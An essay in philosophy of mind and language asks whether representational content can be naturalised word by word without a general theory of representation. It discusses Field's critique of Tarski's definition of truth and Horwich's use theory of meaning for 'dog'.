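# Can representational content be explained case by case, without a general theory of representation?

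## What it would take to explain representation in natural terms

Some things are about other things. A name is about its bearer, a belief that it is snowing in South Bend is about that city, a blue stripe on a map is about a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. *Intentionality* (Speaks 2007) introduces the subject with examples like these. Philosophers call this property intentionality, or aboutness, and many have tried to explain it in terms of natural science. Most have looked for one relation that holds between every representation and the thing it represents. Others, including Paul Horwich, doubt that such a relation exists or that we need one. They think we could explain what each word or thought represents separately, even if there is no explanation of representation in general.

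As ink, the printed mark "dog" has no more to do with dogs than with teapots. Yet the word is true of every dog that has ever lived, including those nobody has met, and of nothing else. Horwich (2008), in *Explaining Intentionality*, makes the same point about "planet", which is true of Mars and Jupiter but not of Aristotle or the number 3. What could people do with a word that would settle so many facts at once?

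### Content, vehicle and error

The mark is a vehicle, meaning the physical or computational item that has a content. Spoken sounds, a neuron's firing and directions in a neural network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) can also be vehicles. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines the conditions under which the vehicle is accurate or true. Many vehicles can have the same content. In an example from Ryder's *Problems of representation II* (2009), John's belief that the sun is bright has the same content as the English sentence "The sun is bright" and its French translation, though the belief is a state of John's mind and the sentences are strings of letters.

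A word's content differs from the collection of things it applies to. In an example Speaks adapts from Quine, "cordate" (a creature with a heart) and "renate" (a creature with kidneys) apply to exactly the same animals, yet calling Dolly the sheep a cordate says something different from calling her a renate. "Zeus" also seems to have a content, although it names nobody. Naturalists mostly concentrate on truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence or belief would be true. Ryder reports that, on the standard view, these are at least part of content.

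Misrepresentation occurs when a vehicle has a content that does not fit the situation. For example, someone who sees a large cat in the distance on a dark night might call it a dog. The word still means what it meant before, and the speaker has made a mistake. Such ordinary mistakes are a serious problem for theories of content. Horwich points out that people are sometimes disposed to apply "dog" to such a cat, so if the word were about whatever people are disposed to call "dog", the speaker would be right. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, gives the argument in terms of causes. If a mental symbol means whatever is apt to cause it, and horsey-looking cows sometimes cause the symbol for horses, then the symbol means *cow or horse*, and the person who misidentifies a cow has thought something true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

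The obvious repair, counting only what happens in good conditions, requires a way to say which conditions are good. Ryder notes that recognising a tuba may take good light while recognising a star takes darkness, so a theorist seems to need to know the content before choosing the conditions. Horwich sees no reason to believe there are general conditions of inquiry under which people would always apply a word correctly, and remarks that no philosopher has come close to specifying them.

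### The naturalist's demand

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), a semantic theory assigns contents to expressions, such as the content *dog* to the word "dog". A metasemantic theory states the facts that give expressions those contents. A naturalist wants a metasemantic theory that relies only on facts that one can state without using meaning, reference, belief or any other notion of representing. To naturalise a content is to explain it by such facts. The base fact for a content is the non-semantic fact that gives a particular vehicle that content.

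The restriction rules out some attractive answers. Horwich argues that we only move the problem if we explain the meaning of "There's a dog" by saying that speakers intend it to communicate their belief that a dog is present. We must then explain what makes a brain state a belief about dogs. Speaks describes the same problem by distinguishing derived intentionality, which a map or a gauge may owe to the minds of the people who use it, from original intentionality, which does not depend on any further representation. Some intentionality must be original because, as Ryder observes, a regress would threaten if every representation needed an interpreter with contentful states of its own.

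The best-known reason for demanding that representation be explained in natural terms comes from Jerry Fodor's book *Psychosemantics* (1987). Fodor supposed that physicists will one day complete their catalogue of the ultimate properties of things, and that spin, charm and charge may be on it but aboutness will not. Fodor concluded, "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." Boghossian quotes the passage and objects that it assumes a property is real only if it appears in the physicists' catalogue or depends on what appears there. Boghossian finds no obvious reason why this must be so.

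Fodor's remark mostly expresses a conviction, but Horwich gives an argument. What a person means by a sentence is surely part of the reason why the person utters it, and an utterance is a physical event. If physical events have physical causes, meaning can help cause the utterance only if physical phenomena give rise to meaning. A determined dualist will reject the premise that physical events have physical causes, and the argument depends on it.

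Neither argument requires a uniform explanation of content. The considerations about physics require only that every content have a physical basis, even if no two bases are alike. Fodor's "something else" is singular and naturally reads as a call for one thing that aboutness always is, which is more than these considerations support.

### Four strengths of explanation

Naturalists also differ over how closely a base fact and a content must be connected. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, sets out several options for the claim that a person means addition by the plus sign. Most of them also apply to the word "dog". Let B be whatever natural property of the word turns out to matter.

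The most demanding option is to analyse the concept by showing that "this word means DOG" is synonymous with "this word has property B". Anyone who understood both sentences could then, in principle, work out the connection by reflection. (Horwich uses capitals to name a meaning, so "dog" and the Portuguese "cão" both mean DOG.) Few naturalists now hope for such an analysis. The only ones Horwich can find are trivial, such as "it means what my word 'dog' means".

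An empirically discovered identity is a weaker requirement. Meaning DOG would be the same property as having B, just as being water is being H2O, which nobody could have discovered by thinking about the words. Horwich recommends looking for such identities as a chemist would, by finding the underlying property that explains the characteristic symptoms. Water's symptoms include boiling at 100 degrees, and the symptoms of a word's meaning are its uses. Boghossian adds that if we can explain something by saying that a substance is water, we must also be able to explain it by saying that the substance is H2O. Likewise, a property proposed as the meaning of a word must explain whatever the meaning explains.

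On a grounding account, the word means DOG *in virtue of* having B, though meaning DOG and having B may be two different properties. Trogdon, in *Placement, Grounding, and Mental Content*, contrasts this with the claim that the natural facts merely necessitate the content. Proponents of grounding take it to be an explanatory relation, or else one that underlies explanations, and necessitation on its own is neither. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, describes the whole project of explaining representation as an attempt to ground intentionality in natural, usually physical, facts.

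Supervenience, the weakest of the four, requires only that there be no difference in content without some natural difference. In his earlier paper, Boghossian points out that this implies that for every content property, some natural property suffices. It leaves open which property that is and why it suffices. Boghossian finds this hard to accept as it stands, because a configuration of molecules and the belief that Lully was a better composer than Purcell are so different that a necessary connection between them seems mysterious. A naturalised theory of meaning is supposed to remove the mystery by identifying a natural property that we can recognise as sufficient.

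Grounding is the most useful standard for asking whether representation has one explanation or many, because it requires a real explanation but not synonymy or identity. But a stronger connection between content and natural facts need not be a more uniform one. Boghossian says that supervenience on dispositions does not require the same sort of disposition to realise a meaning each time. The stronger options also allow variety across contents. For example, "dog" could have its meaning through one identity and "Mars" through quite another. Only an analysis or identity for the general relation *x represents y* would guarantee uniformity.

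### One relation, several, or a separate fact each time

A strongly relational account has this form:

*For all x and y, x represents y if and only if xRy.*

The theorist must find a single relation R, described in non-semantic terms, such that x represents y because R holds between them. According to Horwich, the explanation of "dog" would have to go like this: something people do with the word makes it bear R to all and only dogs; a word is true of whatever it bears R to; so "dog" is true of all and only dogs. It is hard to find one relation that links "dog" to the dogs, "neutrino" to the neutrinos, and "plus" to all the triples of numbers in which the first two add up to the third. Speaks lists candidates for the relation in a similar formula about internal states, including causation in ideal conditions, biological function, and the lawful connections and covariation that Fodor and Fred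 Dretske made central.

A pluralist account divides the field:

*If x belongs to kind 1, x represents y if and only if xR₁y; if x belongs to kind 2, x represents y if and only if xR₂y; and so on.*

Horwich considers a version with one relation for colour terms, another for substance terms and another for size terms, but doubts it would help much, because the theorist would still have to specify ideal conditions for each category. Chalmers is more hopeful about a different division. He says work on naturalising content nearly stopped for two decades after the mid-1990s because no main approach gave a plausible theory of all mental states. Causal theories and theories of biological function looked promising for perception but hopeless for the concept of democracy. Theories based on inference or rational interpretation did better with democracy but left too many contents equally eligible. Recent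 authors have therefore treated different kinds of content separately. Karen Neander uses biological function to explain only perceptual content, Nicholas Shea also limits the scope of his theory, and Robbie Williams builds an interpretive theory of thought on Neander's account.

A piecemeal account gives each content its own base fact:

*x represents dogs because B₁(x); x represents Mars because B₂(x); and so on.*

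It would be a mistake to think of this as pluralism with very small kinds. In a pluralist's formula the represented thing still has a place of its own, the *y* in xR₁y, and one formula covers many values of *y*. B₁ is a condition on the vehicle. Dogs may come into it or they may not, and B₂ need not treat Mars as B₁ treats dogs. (A deflationary account, which denies that there is any substantive relation of reference, truth or representation to explain, goes well with this schema, and Horwich holds both. They are still different claims.)

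The words "red" and "bachelor" show how much the relational and piecemeal projects can differ. In a review of Horwich's 2005 book *Reflections on Meaning*, Macarthur (2007) reports the base facts Horwich gives for each word. For "red" it is a propensity to accept "That is red" in response to the kind of visual experience that a clearly red surface normally produces. For "bachelor" it is our acceptance of the sentence "The bachelors are the unmarried men."

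Suppose that both proposals are right. The base fact for "red" involves red surfaces, and it yields a relation between word and thing, roughly that people tend to apply the word to a thing when the thing is a clear case. This relation does not fit "bachelor", whose base fact connects the word with other words. No bachelor has to be present, and people cannot see that a man is unmarried just by looking at him. So a theorist could have a complete explanation of each word and still have no single relation R that covers both. Katzav (2004), in *Horwich on Meaning and Use*, confirms that, as Horwich understands the theory, even if "red" happens to bear a certain non-semantic relation to red things, nothing in the theory implies that other words bear a relation of that form, or of any form, to the things they apply to.

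Katzav reports that Horwich, having no general rule leading from base facts to contents, accepts that one cannot explain why a given base fact constitutes this meaning and not a slightly different one. That is a large concession if the aim is to explain representation. The two proposals are also open to doubt. Macarthur doubts that the one for "red" can account for ordinary remarks about red things in the dark, or about ink that looks black in the bottle. For this comparison, however, the proposals only have to illustrate the form that a piecemeal account could take.

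Conversely, finding R would give us the separate explanations, since we could explain "dog" by the fact that it bears R to dogs and "Mars" by the fact that it bears R to Mars. Defining xRy as "B₁(x) and y is a dog, or B₂(x) and y is Mars, or …" would construct a relation of a sort from the separate explanations, but it would only restate the list of base facts. Hartry Field argued against Alfred Tarski that such lists do not explain, comparing them to a table of chemical valences.

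Ryder raises a different worry, about setting thresholds "piecemeal". Some theorists hold that a state represents whatever it correlates with well enough. Judgements of temperature and judgements of anger differ in reliability, so no single threshold will do. Ryder argues that setting the threshold "representation by representation" would be circular, because one would have to know the content in advance. This is a good objection to a threshold whose only merit is that it delivers the content the theorist already had in mind. It has less force when there is an independent reason to choose the base fact. Chemists knew which stuff was water before they knew its composition, but this didn't undermine the identification of water with H2O, because H2O explains the boiling point whether or not anyone had water in mind. A piecemeal account of "dog" likewise needs a base fact that explains something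 regardless of what content the theorist had in mind.

Eight cases show how often such facts are available. The first two are names and the word "dog", because the dispute over lists began with language. The next two are a belief about Mars and the plus sign, where limited natural facts have to determine endlessly many contents or applications. The frog's fly detector and the rat's place cells come from the study of brains, where relational theories look most promising. The last two, a language model feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" and the board squares inside a network that plays Othello, come from AI research in which people already assign contents to particular vehicles without an agreed theory of representation.

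## A table of valences and a list of names: Field's objection to Tarski

In the early 1930s many scientifically minded philosophers distrusted the word "true" because they could not see how a link between words and things fitted into a scientific picture of the world. Opinion changed after the Polish logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for certain languages without using any semantic terms. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, quotes Karl Popper as one of those who stopped hesitating to use the word once they knew of Tarski's work.

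Tarski first reduced the truth of sentences to what names denote and what predicates apply to. He then listed what each name denotes and what each predicate applies to. Field thought the list worthless as an explanation. A piecemeal account of representation also goes item by item, so we need to know exactly what is wrong with Tarski's list.

### Truth in a scrap of German

Take a language with two names, "Wien" and "Genf", and two predicates, "ist eine Hauptstadt" and "liegt an einem See". Add the sign ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". The definition itself is in English, and it starts with three rules:

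- A name followed by a predicate is true if and only if there is an object that the name denotes and the predicate applies to that object.
- ¬S is true if and only if S is not true.
- S ∧ T is true if and only if S is true and T is true.

"Denotes" and "applies to" are semantic terms just as "true" is. To get rid of them, Tarski goes through the vocabulary:

- A name n denotes an object a if and only if n is "Wien" and a is Vienna, or n is "Genf" and a is Geneva.
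- A predicate P applies to an object a if and only if P is "ist eine Hauptstadt" and a is a capital city, or P is "liegt an einem See" and a lies on a lake.

We can now work out when "Genf ist eine Hauptstadt" is true.

1. By the rule for names and predicates, it is true if and only if there is an object a that "Genf" denotes and to which "ist eine Hauptstadt" applies.
2. By the list of names, "Genf" denotes a if and only if a is Geneva. (The line for "Wien" drops out, because "Genf" is a different word.)
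3. By the list of predicates, "ist eine Hauptstadt" applies to a if and only if a is a capital city.
4. So the sentence is true if and only if some object is Geneva and is a capital city. In other words, it is true if and only if Geneva is a capital city.

No semantic term remains in the condition. Geneva is not a capital, so the sentence is false and its negation is true. Tarski required that a definition of truth imply a statement like the one in step 4 for every sentence of the language. This definition does. Four entries are enough for infinitely many sentences because we can apply the rules for ¬ and ∧ repeatedly.

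Tarski had no objection to lists. Speaks (2005), in *Tarski's theory of truth*, points out that for a language of only a hundred sentences, Tarski would have accepted a list of each sentence with its truth condition. He listed names and predicates instead because most languages have infinitely many sentences.

To handle "Everything is a capital", Tarski also assigns objects to variables, because the sentence does not consist of smaller sentences and few languages have a name for every object. Let s be a sequence of objects, with the first assigned to the variable x₁, the second to x₂ and so on. "For every xₖ, F" is true relative to s if and only if F is true relative to every sequence that differs from s at most in the k-th place. The choice of s makes no difference to whether a complete sentence is true. Putnam (2014), in *A second post on Tarski*, explains how logicians can turn such step-by-step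 rules into one explicit definition, given enough set theory. The resulting predicate applies to exactly the true sentences of the language, though Putnam denies that it expresses the ordinary concept of truth.

### What the chemist's list lacks

Field admires the rules. They explain the truth of a whole sentence by the semantic features of its parts, and a new name requires no new rule, whereas a list of names would need a new line. The rules also handle ambiguity. One person who says "John takes grass" may mean that John Smith smokes marijuana, and another may mean that John Jones steals lawn material. If we apply the rules to particular utterances, each is true or false depending on whom the speaker means by "John" and what the speaker means by "grass". A list with a single line for "John" can't distinguish these uses.

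Field's main complaint, however, is that the list explains nothing, and here the comparison is with chemistry. The valence of an element is a whole number that represents how its atoms combine with others. Late in the nineteenth century a chemist could have offered this definition:

*For every element E and number n, E has valence n if and only if E = potassium and n = +1, or E = sodium and n = +1, or …, or E = sulphur and n = −2.*

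The definition contains no chemical term except the names of the elements, but even if every entry were correct, it would not have told anyone what valence is in physical terms. Physicists and chemists found that out early in the twentieth century, when they traced valence to the structure of atoms. Field argues that if all such efforts had failed, scientists would eventually have had to give up either valence or physicalism, the doctrine that physical facts can in principle explain all the others. The list would not have let them keep both. Field remarks that by Tarski's standard even witchcraft would be compatible with physics if witches cast only finitely many spells, because we could define "casts a spell on" by listing every witch with her victims.

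The lists for "denotes" and "applies to" have the same form as the list of valences. Field also argues that nothing of interest in Tarski's definition depends on them. Tarski's theory is logically equivalent to the lists plus the rules, with "denotes" and "applies to" left unexplained in the rules. If the lists are of no interest, all the interest lies in the rules, which take semantic notions for granted. So Tarski reduced truth only to other semantic notions. The remaining task is to explain in physical terms how simple words come to stand for things. Field writes that looking for real reductions serves scientists well, and that "we'd be crazy to give it up in linguistics".

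Field agrees that the lists eliminate the word "denotes" from many sentences, and one could reply that this was the point of defining it. For example, "Smith used a proper name to denote Germany" becomes "Smith uttered 'Deutschland'". But the method runs into trouble with sentences about what would have been the case if people had used a word differently, because the lists leave out how people use words. By the definition above, "Genf" denotes Geneva because "Genf" is the word "Genf" and Geneva is Geneva, regardless of what German speakers do. If they had always used "Genf" for Graz, the word would have denoted Graz, but the definition would still have assigned Geneva to it.

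In a footnote to *The Philosophical Problem Of Truth-Of* (1975), a reply to Field in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, Cummins illustrates the same gap with a predicate. We would naturally say that "red" is true of blood because blood is red. But we could easily construct a language in which "red" is true of blood because blood is a liquid. Blood is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in whatever connects the word with red things in our language and with liquids in the other. Cummins concludes that anyone who gives this kind of explanation must eventually explain the connection.

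### One explanation or many

So a correct list is not an explanation, and each entry needs a base fact. It doesn't follow that all the entries need the same kind of base fact. The valence example may suggest that they do, because a single theory of atomic structure explains both potassium's valence and sulphur's. But the old list neither explained its entries nor connected them, and atomic theory corrected these two faults at once.

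Field's argument depends only on the lack of explanation. Suppose potassium had combined as it does because of one physical feature and sulphur because of another, and there had been no general formula for deriving valence from structure. Physicists could still have explained why each element combines as it does, so they would not have had to choose between valence and physicalism.

Cummins makes a similar point in another footnote. The phrase "bonds with or dissolves in" picks out no significant physical relation, but a physicalist has no reason to object to it as long as every case of bonding or dissolving has a physical explanation, "somehow or other". Field's own illustration of physicalism also concerns particular cases. If a woman has one son with haemophilia and one without, and the genetic explanation is that one ovum had a gene the other lacked, then the two ova must differ physically.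 This implies nothing about every other haemophiliac. Haemophilia can result from faults in different genes, and nobody thinks that makes it less physical.

Still, the example of valence gives some support to uniformity. Elements with the same valence combine in similar proportions. If their atoms had nothing relevant in common, this would be a long run of coincidences, and chemists could not have predicted the valence of a newly made element. Whether the analogy supports a uniform theory of reference therefore depends on whether reference, like valence, has regularities of its own that need explaining.

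Field offers one candidate, an inference we make about any subject. When a friend returns from Alabama and reports a foot of snow, we judge that he is probably telling the truth and conclude that there is snow in Alabama. But this inference works because the friend can recognize snow and has no reason to lie, and because we know that "there is a foot of snow" is true only if there is a foot of snow. It is not obvious that the inference also needs a common mechanism behind "snow", "Alabama" and every other word. The chemical analogy can't settle this, because chemists had independent evidence that valence was a physically important property.

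Field himself expected the explanation of reference to vary somewhat from word to word. He based his hopes on the causal theories that Saul Kripke and others were then developing. On these theories, "Cicero" denotes Cicero partly because people have passed the name down from those who knew him. "Muon" applies to muons partly because muons caused the evidence that physicists had, and laymen took the word from the physicists. Field doubts that anyone expects a purely causal theory to work even for names of past physical objects, and a word like "seven" looks harder still, since the number seven does not seem to cause anything. He also notes that "I" denotes whoever utters it, while "John" follows much more complex rules that Field has "no idea how to formulate".

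Even a single entry may depend on more than one kind of base fact. Cummins suggests that different people may produce words with the same application through quite different inner processes, as two adding machines may compute the same sums with different algorithms.

In *Metasemantics, Moderate Inflationism, and Correspondence Truth*, Moore (2022) builds on this variety to propose a pluralist account that does not try to reduce reference. Moore keeps Field's order of explanation, from the reference of words to the truth of sentences, but thinks that philosophers in this tradition overreached when they required an analysis or reduction of reference to more fundamental relations. Field's argument allows this pluralism but still requires each entry to have a physical basis, so a naturalist who follows Moore will still want to know what physical facts underlie each kind of reference.

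### Whether reference needs a physical basis at all

Perhaps Tarski never meant to provide the reduction that Field found missing. Putnam is not certain that he did, and notes that Tarski seems to give up on the ordinary notion of truth early in his original paper. But Field cites Tarski's remark that without definitions it would be difficult to bring semantics into harmony with physicalism. "Physicalism" may, however, have meant something less demanding in the 1930s than it did to Field. If it required only that scientists be able to define semantic words in vocabulary they already accepted, Tarski succeeded, though this would not make his lists any more explanatory.

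John McDowell's reply is more radical. McDowell (1978), in *Physicalism and primitive denotation*, acknowledges a large debt to Donald Davidson, and Hoffmann, in *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, sets out what the two have in common. They accept physicalism but deny that reference is what connects language to the world. On their view, sentences or whole languages have meaning first, and words have meaning only through them. "Denotes" is a theorist's device for deriving the right truth conditions from a finite vocabulary, and once we know how it does this, there is nothing more to know about it. In the German example, we would test a theory by whether it gives the right truth conditions for what German speakers say. Pairing "Genf" with Geneva is justified if it helps to produce those truth conditions, and it needs no physical explanation of its own.

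Hoffmann objects that a thing can depend on something else and still be real and explanatory. We explain the behaviour of ordinary objects in terms of atoms, even though we explain atoms in terms of smaller particles. Words could likewise get their reference from their role in sentences and still help explain what the sentences mean.

Even if Davidson and McDowell are right about words, something must still give the sentence "Genf ist eine Hauptstadt" the truth condition that Geneva is a capital, rather than that Geneva lies on a lake. A list of sentences with their truth conditions would not explain this any better than a list of names explains denotation. So Field's demand for an explanation still applies, but to sentences or to the language as a whole. This is also awkward for a piecemeal theorist, because if the facts about use fix the truth conditions of many sentences together, there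 may be no separate fact that gives "Genf" its content.

Hoffmann prefers to concede that Tarski's definition may be incomplete as physics but deny that this makes it defective as an account of the concept of truth. In Hoffmann's view, we understand truth, reference and meaning only through one another, so no definition in simpler terms is possible and the lists give us all that a definition could. But Field's stated aim is to reduce truth, not to analyse the meaning of the word, and Hoffmann admits that Field is not explicit about any conceptual defect. Hoffmann may well be right about the concept, but this defence does not answer the comparison with valence.

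Pruss (2009), in *What's wrong with Tarski's definition of application?*, agrees with Field that the list fails but thinks Field's argument insufficient. Pruss focuses on the ellipsis. Such a definition gives a few entries and leaves the reader to continue, which takes a rule. Pruss compares it to a definition on which x is in pain if and only if x is human and x's C-fibres are firing, or x is a Martian and x's "subfrontal oscillator" has a low frequency, and so on. To continue this definition, we must take the next kind of creature that can feel pain and write down whatever realises pain in that kind, so we need the concept of pain even though no entry contains the word.

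With English predicates we can follow a spelling rule by copying the predicate inside quotation marks, then copying it again without them, next to the variable. Other languages may join predicates to subjects differently. Pruss imagines creatures who dance their sentences, indicating the subject by the pattern of the dance and the predicate by its speed. A rule for every possible language would have to tell us to form the sentence that applies the predicate to the object. To follow that rule, we would already have to understand what it is for a predicate to apply to something.

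Pruss grants that the problem does not arise for English alone, so this argument does not count against a finished list for one language, though Field's does. The argument also bears on the piecemeal schema, which ends in "and so on". If the only way to continue the schema is to add whatever makes the next vehicle represent what it does, the schema does not define representation. A piecemeal theorist can accept that, as long as there is an independent reason to choose each base fact, because the aim was to explain particular contents.

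Field also considers an opponent, modelled on W. V. Quine, who thinks there is nothing left to explain. On this view, the word "true" is clear enough because we learn to accept every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". Field replies that "valence" and "gene" were also perfectly clear before anyone reduced them. Their reduction, not their clarity, showed that they were compatible with physicalism. This is a good reply if truth and reference help explain things as genes do, but the comparison is much weaker if we need truth and reference only to talk about sentences in general and to repeat what others have said.

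Hoffmann reports that Field later became a deflationist and abandoned the objection. A deflationist can agree that Tarski's lists explain nothing, and add that there is no substantive relation of denoting to explain. Horwich takes this view of reference. But German speakers could have used "Genf" to name Graz, and some fact about how they use the word gives it the meaning it has. A deflationist who is also a naturalist still has to find that fact, and a corresponding one for "dog".

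## The word "dog": Horwich's separate explanation for each word

Horwich thinks a fairly ordinary fact explains why "dog" is true of dogs. People's use of the word gives it a meaning, and because of that meaning it is true of dogs. He thinks the task has seemed hopeless only because philosophers have tried to connect the word's use to dogs without going through its meaning.

### The demand for a direct explanation

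Let Act57 be whatever people do with "dog" that gives it its meaning. (The name is a placeholder, and Horwich does not describe the activity.) An explanation of the usual sort would have five steps:

1. People do Act57 with "dog".
2. If people do Act57 with "dog", the word bears relation R to every dog and to nothing else.
3. So "dog" bears R to every dog and to nothing else.
4. A word is true of a thing if and only if the word bears R to the thing.
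5. So "dog" is true of every dog and of nothing else.

R must meet two demanding requirements. First, Act57 must be describable in non-semantic terms, for example as behaviour or as computation in the brain, so if doing it guarantees that "dog" bears R to the dogs, R must be non-semantic too. Second, by step 4, a word's being true of a thing must consist in the word's bearing R to that thing, for "neutrino" as much as for "dog".

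R can't be the obvious candidate, our disposition to apply the word to the thing, because people can mistake a cat for a dog on a dark night. If R were that disposition, "dog" would bear R to the cat, so step 2 would be false, and by step 4 the word would be true of the cat.

Restricting R to ideal circumstances does not help if, as Horwich thinks, we have no reason to believe such circumstances exist. Defining them as circumstances in which nobody misapplies the word would rely on a semantic term, "misapplies".

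The same difficulty leads Horwich to doubt, in a footnote, that several relations would do much better than one, since each category of word would need its own ideal conditions. This is a good objection to a pluralist whose relations are all dispositions to apply words in ideal conditions, but not to one who relies on other relations. For example, the chain of speakers that connects our name "Cicero" with Cicero does not depend on what anyone would say in ideal conditions. Horwich also admits that the failure of the most attractive candidate only shifts the burden of proof to those who think there is an R, and does not prove that there is none.

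This failure led Kripke, whose argument Horwich is reconstructing, to doubt that there are any facts about meaning. Horwich instead rejects the demand.

### Defining "true of" through meaning

In 3:16 AM's *deflationism and wittgenstein*, Horwich says that traditional theories of truth looked for a single underlying property that any proposition must have to count as true. Deflationists deny that there is such a property. According to Horwich, we understand "true" because we accept, for any sentence u, that if u means that p, then u is true if and only if p. The word is useful mainly for generalising, as when someone says "everything the witness said was true" instead of repeating it all.

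Horwich treats "true of" in the same way. We understand it because we accept conditionals such as these:

- If a word means DOG, it is true of all dogs and only dogs.
- If a word means CAR, it is true of all cars and only cars.

These conditionals go from what a word means to what it is true of, so they allow a shorter explanation that doesn't mention R. People do Act57 with "dog", doing Act57 with a word constitutes its meaning DOG, and a word that means DOG is true of all dogs and only dogs. The second claim is an empirical identification, like the claim that water is H2O, and the third follows from how we define "true of".

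Unlike Tarski's list, this explanation accounts for how a word's meaning would differ if speakers had used it differently. Tarski's list would still have assigned Geneva to "Genf" even if German speakers had always used that name for Graz. On Horwich's account, if English speakers had used "dog" as they in fact use "cat", "dog" would have meant CAT and been true of cats.

So Horwich agrees that use settles what a word is true of. Vignolo (2008), in *Horwich and Miller on Dispositionalist Theories of Meaning*, describes a distinction Horwich drew in 1995 between two senses of "determine". In the weak sense, meaning determines extension (the collection of things a word is true of) if words with the same meaning always have the same extension. In the strong sense, we must also be able to work out the extension from the facts about use, by finding the relation R and then identifying the things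 the word bears R to. Horwich accepts the weak claim and rejects the strong one.

The rejection limits what we can infer about foreign words. As Vignolo describes the method, a theorist finds a foreign word's extension by checking whether foreigners use it as we use some word of ours. If they do, the two words have the same meaning and therefore the same extension. But if no word of ours is used that way, we could know everything about how people use the foreign word and still have no conditional specifying what it is true of, at least until we had learned the word ourselves. With R we could have worked this out, just as chemists with a general theory of valence could predict the valence of a newly made element.

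### The schmoo analogy

Horwich defends the indirect route with an invented phrase. Suppose we stipulate that anything made of plastic is "schmoo of" the dogs. A credit card is then schmoo of the dog Pooch, but a nickel is not. Suppose a chemist then proposes that plastic is XYZ. Someone objects that the chemist must first explain directly, without relying on the stipulation about plastic, why things made of XYZ are schmoo of exactly the dogs, and not of all the dogs except Fido, who lives on Alpha Centauri.

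The complaint is absurd because no such explanation is possible. The chemist defends the theory on chemical grounds, and the stipulation accounts for the connection to Fido. Horwich thinks that a philosopher who identifies the meaning DOG with some pattern of use is in the same position. On his view, the philosopher must give evidence that the pattern constitutes the meaning, but need not also explain how the pattern connects the word to distant dogs.

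Horwich considers three objections. The first is that nobody introduced "true of" by stipulation, the way we just introduced "schmoo". Horwich replies that nobody introduced "bachelor" that way either. We still say that it abbreviates "unmarried man", because the best explanation of how we use "bachelor" is that we treat the two expressions as interchangeable. Similarly, it is enough if the best explanation of how we use "true of" is that we accept the conditionals.

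Another objection is that Act57 should have to explain why a word that means DOG is true of dogs. After all, we identify water with H2O partly because being H2O explains why water boils at 100 degrees. Horwich answers that we understand "boils at 100 degrees" independently of the word "water", whereas we understand "true of" only through "means".

This answer assumes that deflationism is correct. An opponent can accept the conditionals but read them in the opposite direction, using "true of" to help define "means DOG". Horwich agrees that this approach deserves serious consideration, but says it fails because nobody can explain directly how our activity with a word makes it true of dogs, or what more the word would need, besides being true of dogs, to mean DOG.

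Horwich's case rests mainly on the last reply, which argues from the lack of success of candidates for R. He examines only dispositions in detail, so the reply's strength depends on how other candidates fare. The schmoo analogy would also fail if being true of dogs had effects of its own, as being H2O does. A deflationist can explain apparent effects of this kind without the word "true". People who act on true sentences about where the dog is tend to find the dog, and the deflationist can explain each success separately: Anna looked in the yard because she thought the dog was there, and it was there.

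### The constitution fallacy

Being true of something is a relation between a word and a thing. It is natural to infer that whatever constitutes it must also relate the word to the thing, and Horwich calls this inference the constitution fallacy. The credit card shows why one might distrust it. Being schmoo of Pooch relates the card to a dog, but the card qualifies because of the material it consists of, which has nothing to do with dogs. "Means DOG" also looks like the name of a relation, this time between a word and a meaning. A regularity in the use of the word could constitute that fact without having a place in it for dogs, or for an entity called DOG. (Horwich leaves open whether meaning is really as relational as it looks.)

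Collins (2002), in *Horwich's Sting*, describes the alleged fallacy as letting the form of what we want to explain restrict the form of the explanation. Horwich accuses Davidson's followers of it because they use theories of truth like Tarski's to explain what sentences mean. Collins replies that the charge does not apply to them, since they do not analyse meaning at all. Collins (2001), in *Truth Conditions Without Interpretation*, had already argued that a theory of meaning is primarily meant to explain phenomena, such as our ability to understand complex expressions, rather than to analyse the property of having meaning. A theorist who says that speakers know a truth theory for their language proposes an explanation of that ability, but does not say what constitutes the meaning of "dog".

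This is a fair defence of Davidson's followers, but it doesn't make the inference valid. Philosophers such as Fodor and Dretske do want to know what gives a mental symbol its content, and they would need some reason other than the form of "x represents y" to expect the answer to be a relation. They may have one, since many relational facts, such as being someone's aunt, do consist in further relations. The fallacy is only to assume in advance that content must be like this.

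### Finding the law for each word

If the theorist cannot choose a base fact by checking that it connects "dog" with dogs, they need another way to choose it. Horwich proposes to look for the property of the word that does most to explain its overall use, and suggests that this will be a law-like tendency to accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances. Katzav calls this the word's basic acceptance property and adds a refinement from Horwich's 1998 book *Meaning*. There, Horwich identifies a word's meaning with the fact that this tendency is the source of every use people make of the word, rather than with the tendency itself. Without this refinement, a word used according to law A would have the same meaning as a word used according to both A and a further law B, because A governs the use of both.

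Speaks (2008), in *Horwich’s use theory of meaning*, gives four of Horwich's laws and classifies them by type:

| Word | What speakers tend to accept | Type of law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| red | "That is red", when they have the sort of visual experience that red surfaces normally cause | perceptual |
| and | the inference from two sentences to their conjunction, and back again | inferential |
| water | that a thing is water if and only if it has the underlying nature of the stuff in our seas and rivers | natural kind |
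| true | provisionally, each instance of "'p' is true if and only if p" | sentential |

In *A fresh look at compositionality*, Horwich suggests that the law for "bachelor" is that people accept "The bachelors are the unmarried men" unconditionally. Only the laws for "red" and "water" mention things that the words are true of, and they do so in different ways.

"Dog" could resemble either "red" or "water". People may tend to accept "That's a dog" when they get a good look at one, or they may accept that a thing is a dog if and only if it has the same underlying nature as the familiar animals that bark and fetch sticks. Either law would help explain why someone mistakes a distant cat for a dog in the dark. Under the first law, the speaker accepts "That's a dog" because the cat, at that distance, looks like the animals in the clear cases. The law helps explain the mistake even though it covers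 only the clear cases. The speaker is mistaken because "dog" means DOG and the animal is a cat. The theorist doesn't have to specify conditions in which people would be right about everything.

The phrases "a good look" and "normally" bring ideal conditions back in, but only in a modest form. These conditions apply to a single word, and they need to explain how people use it without guaranteeing a correct answer about every object in the universe.

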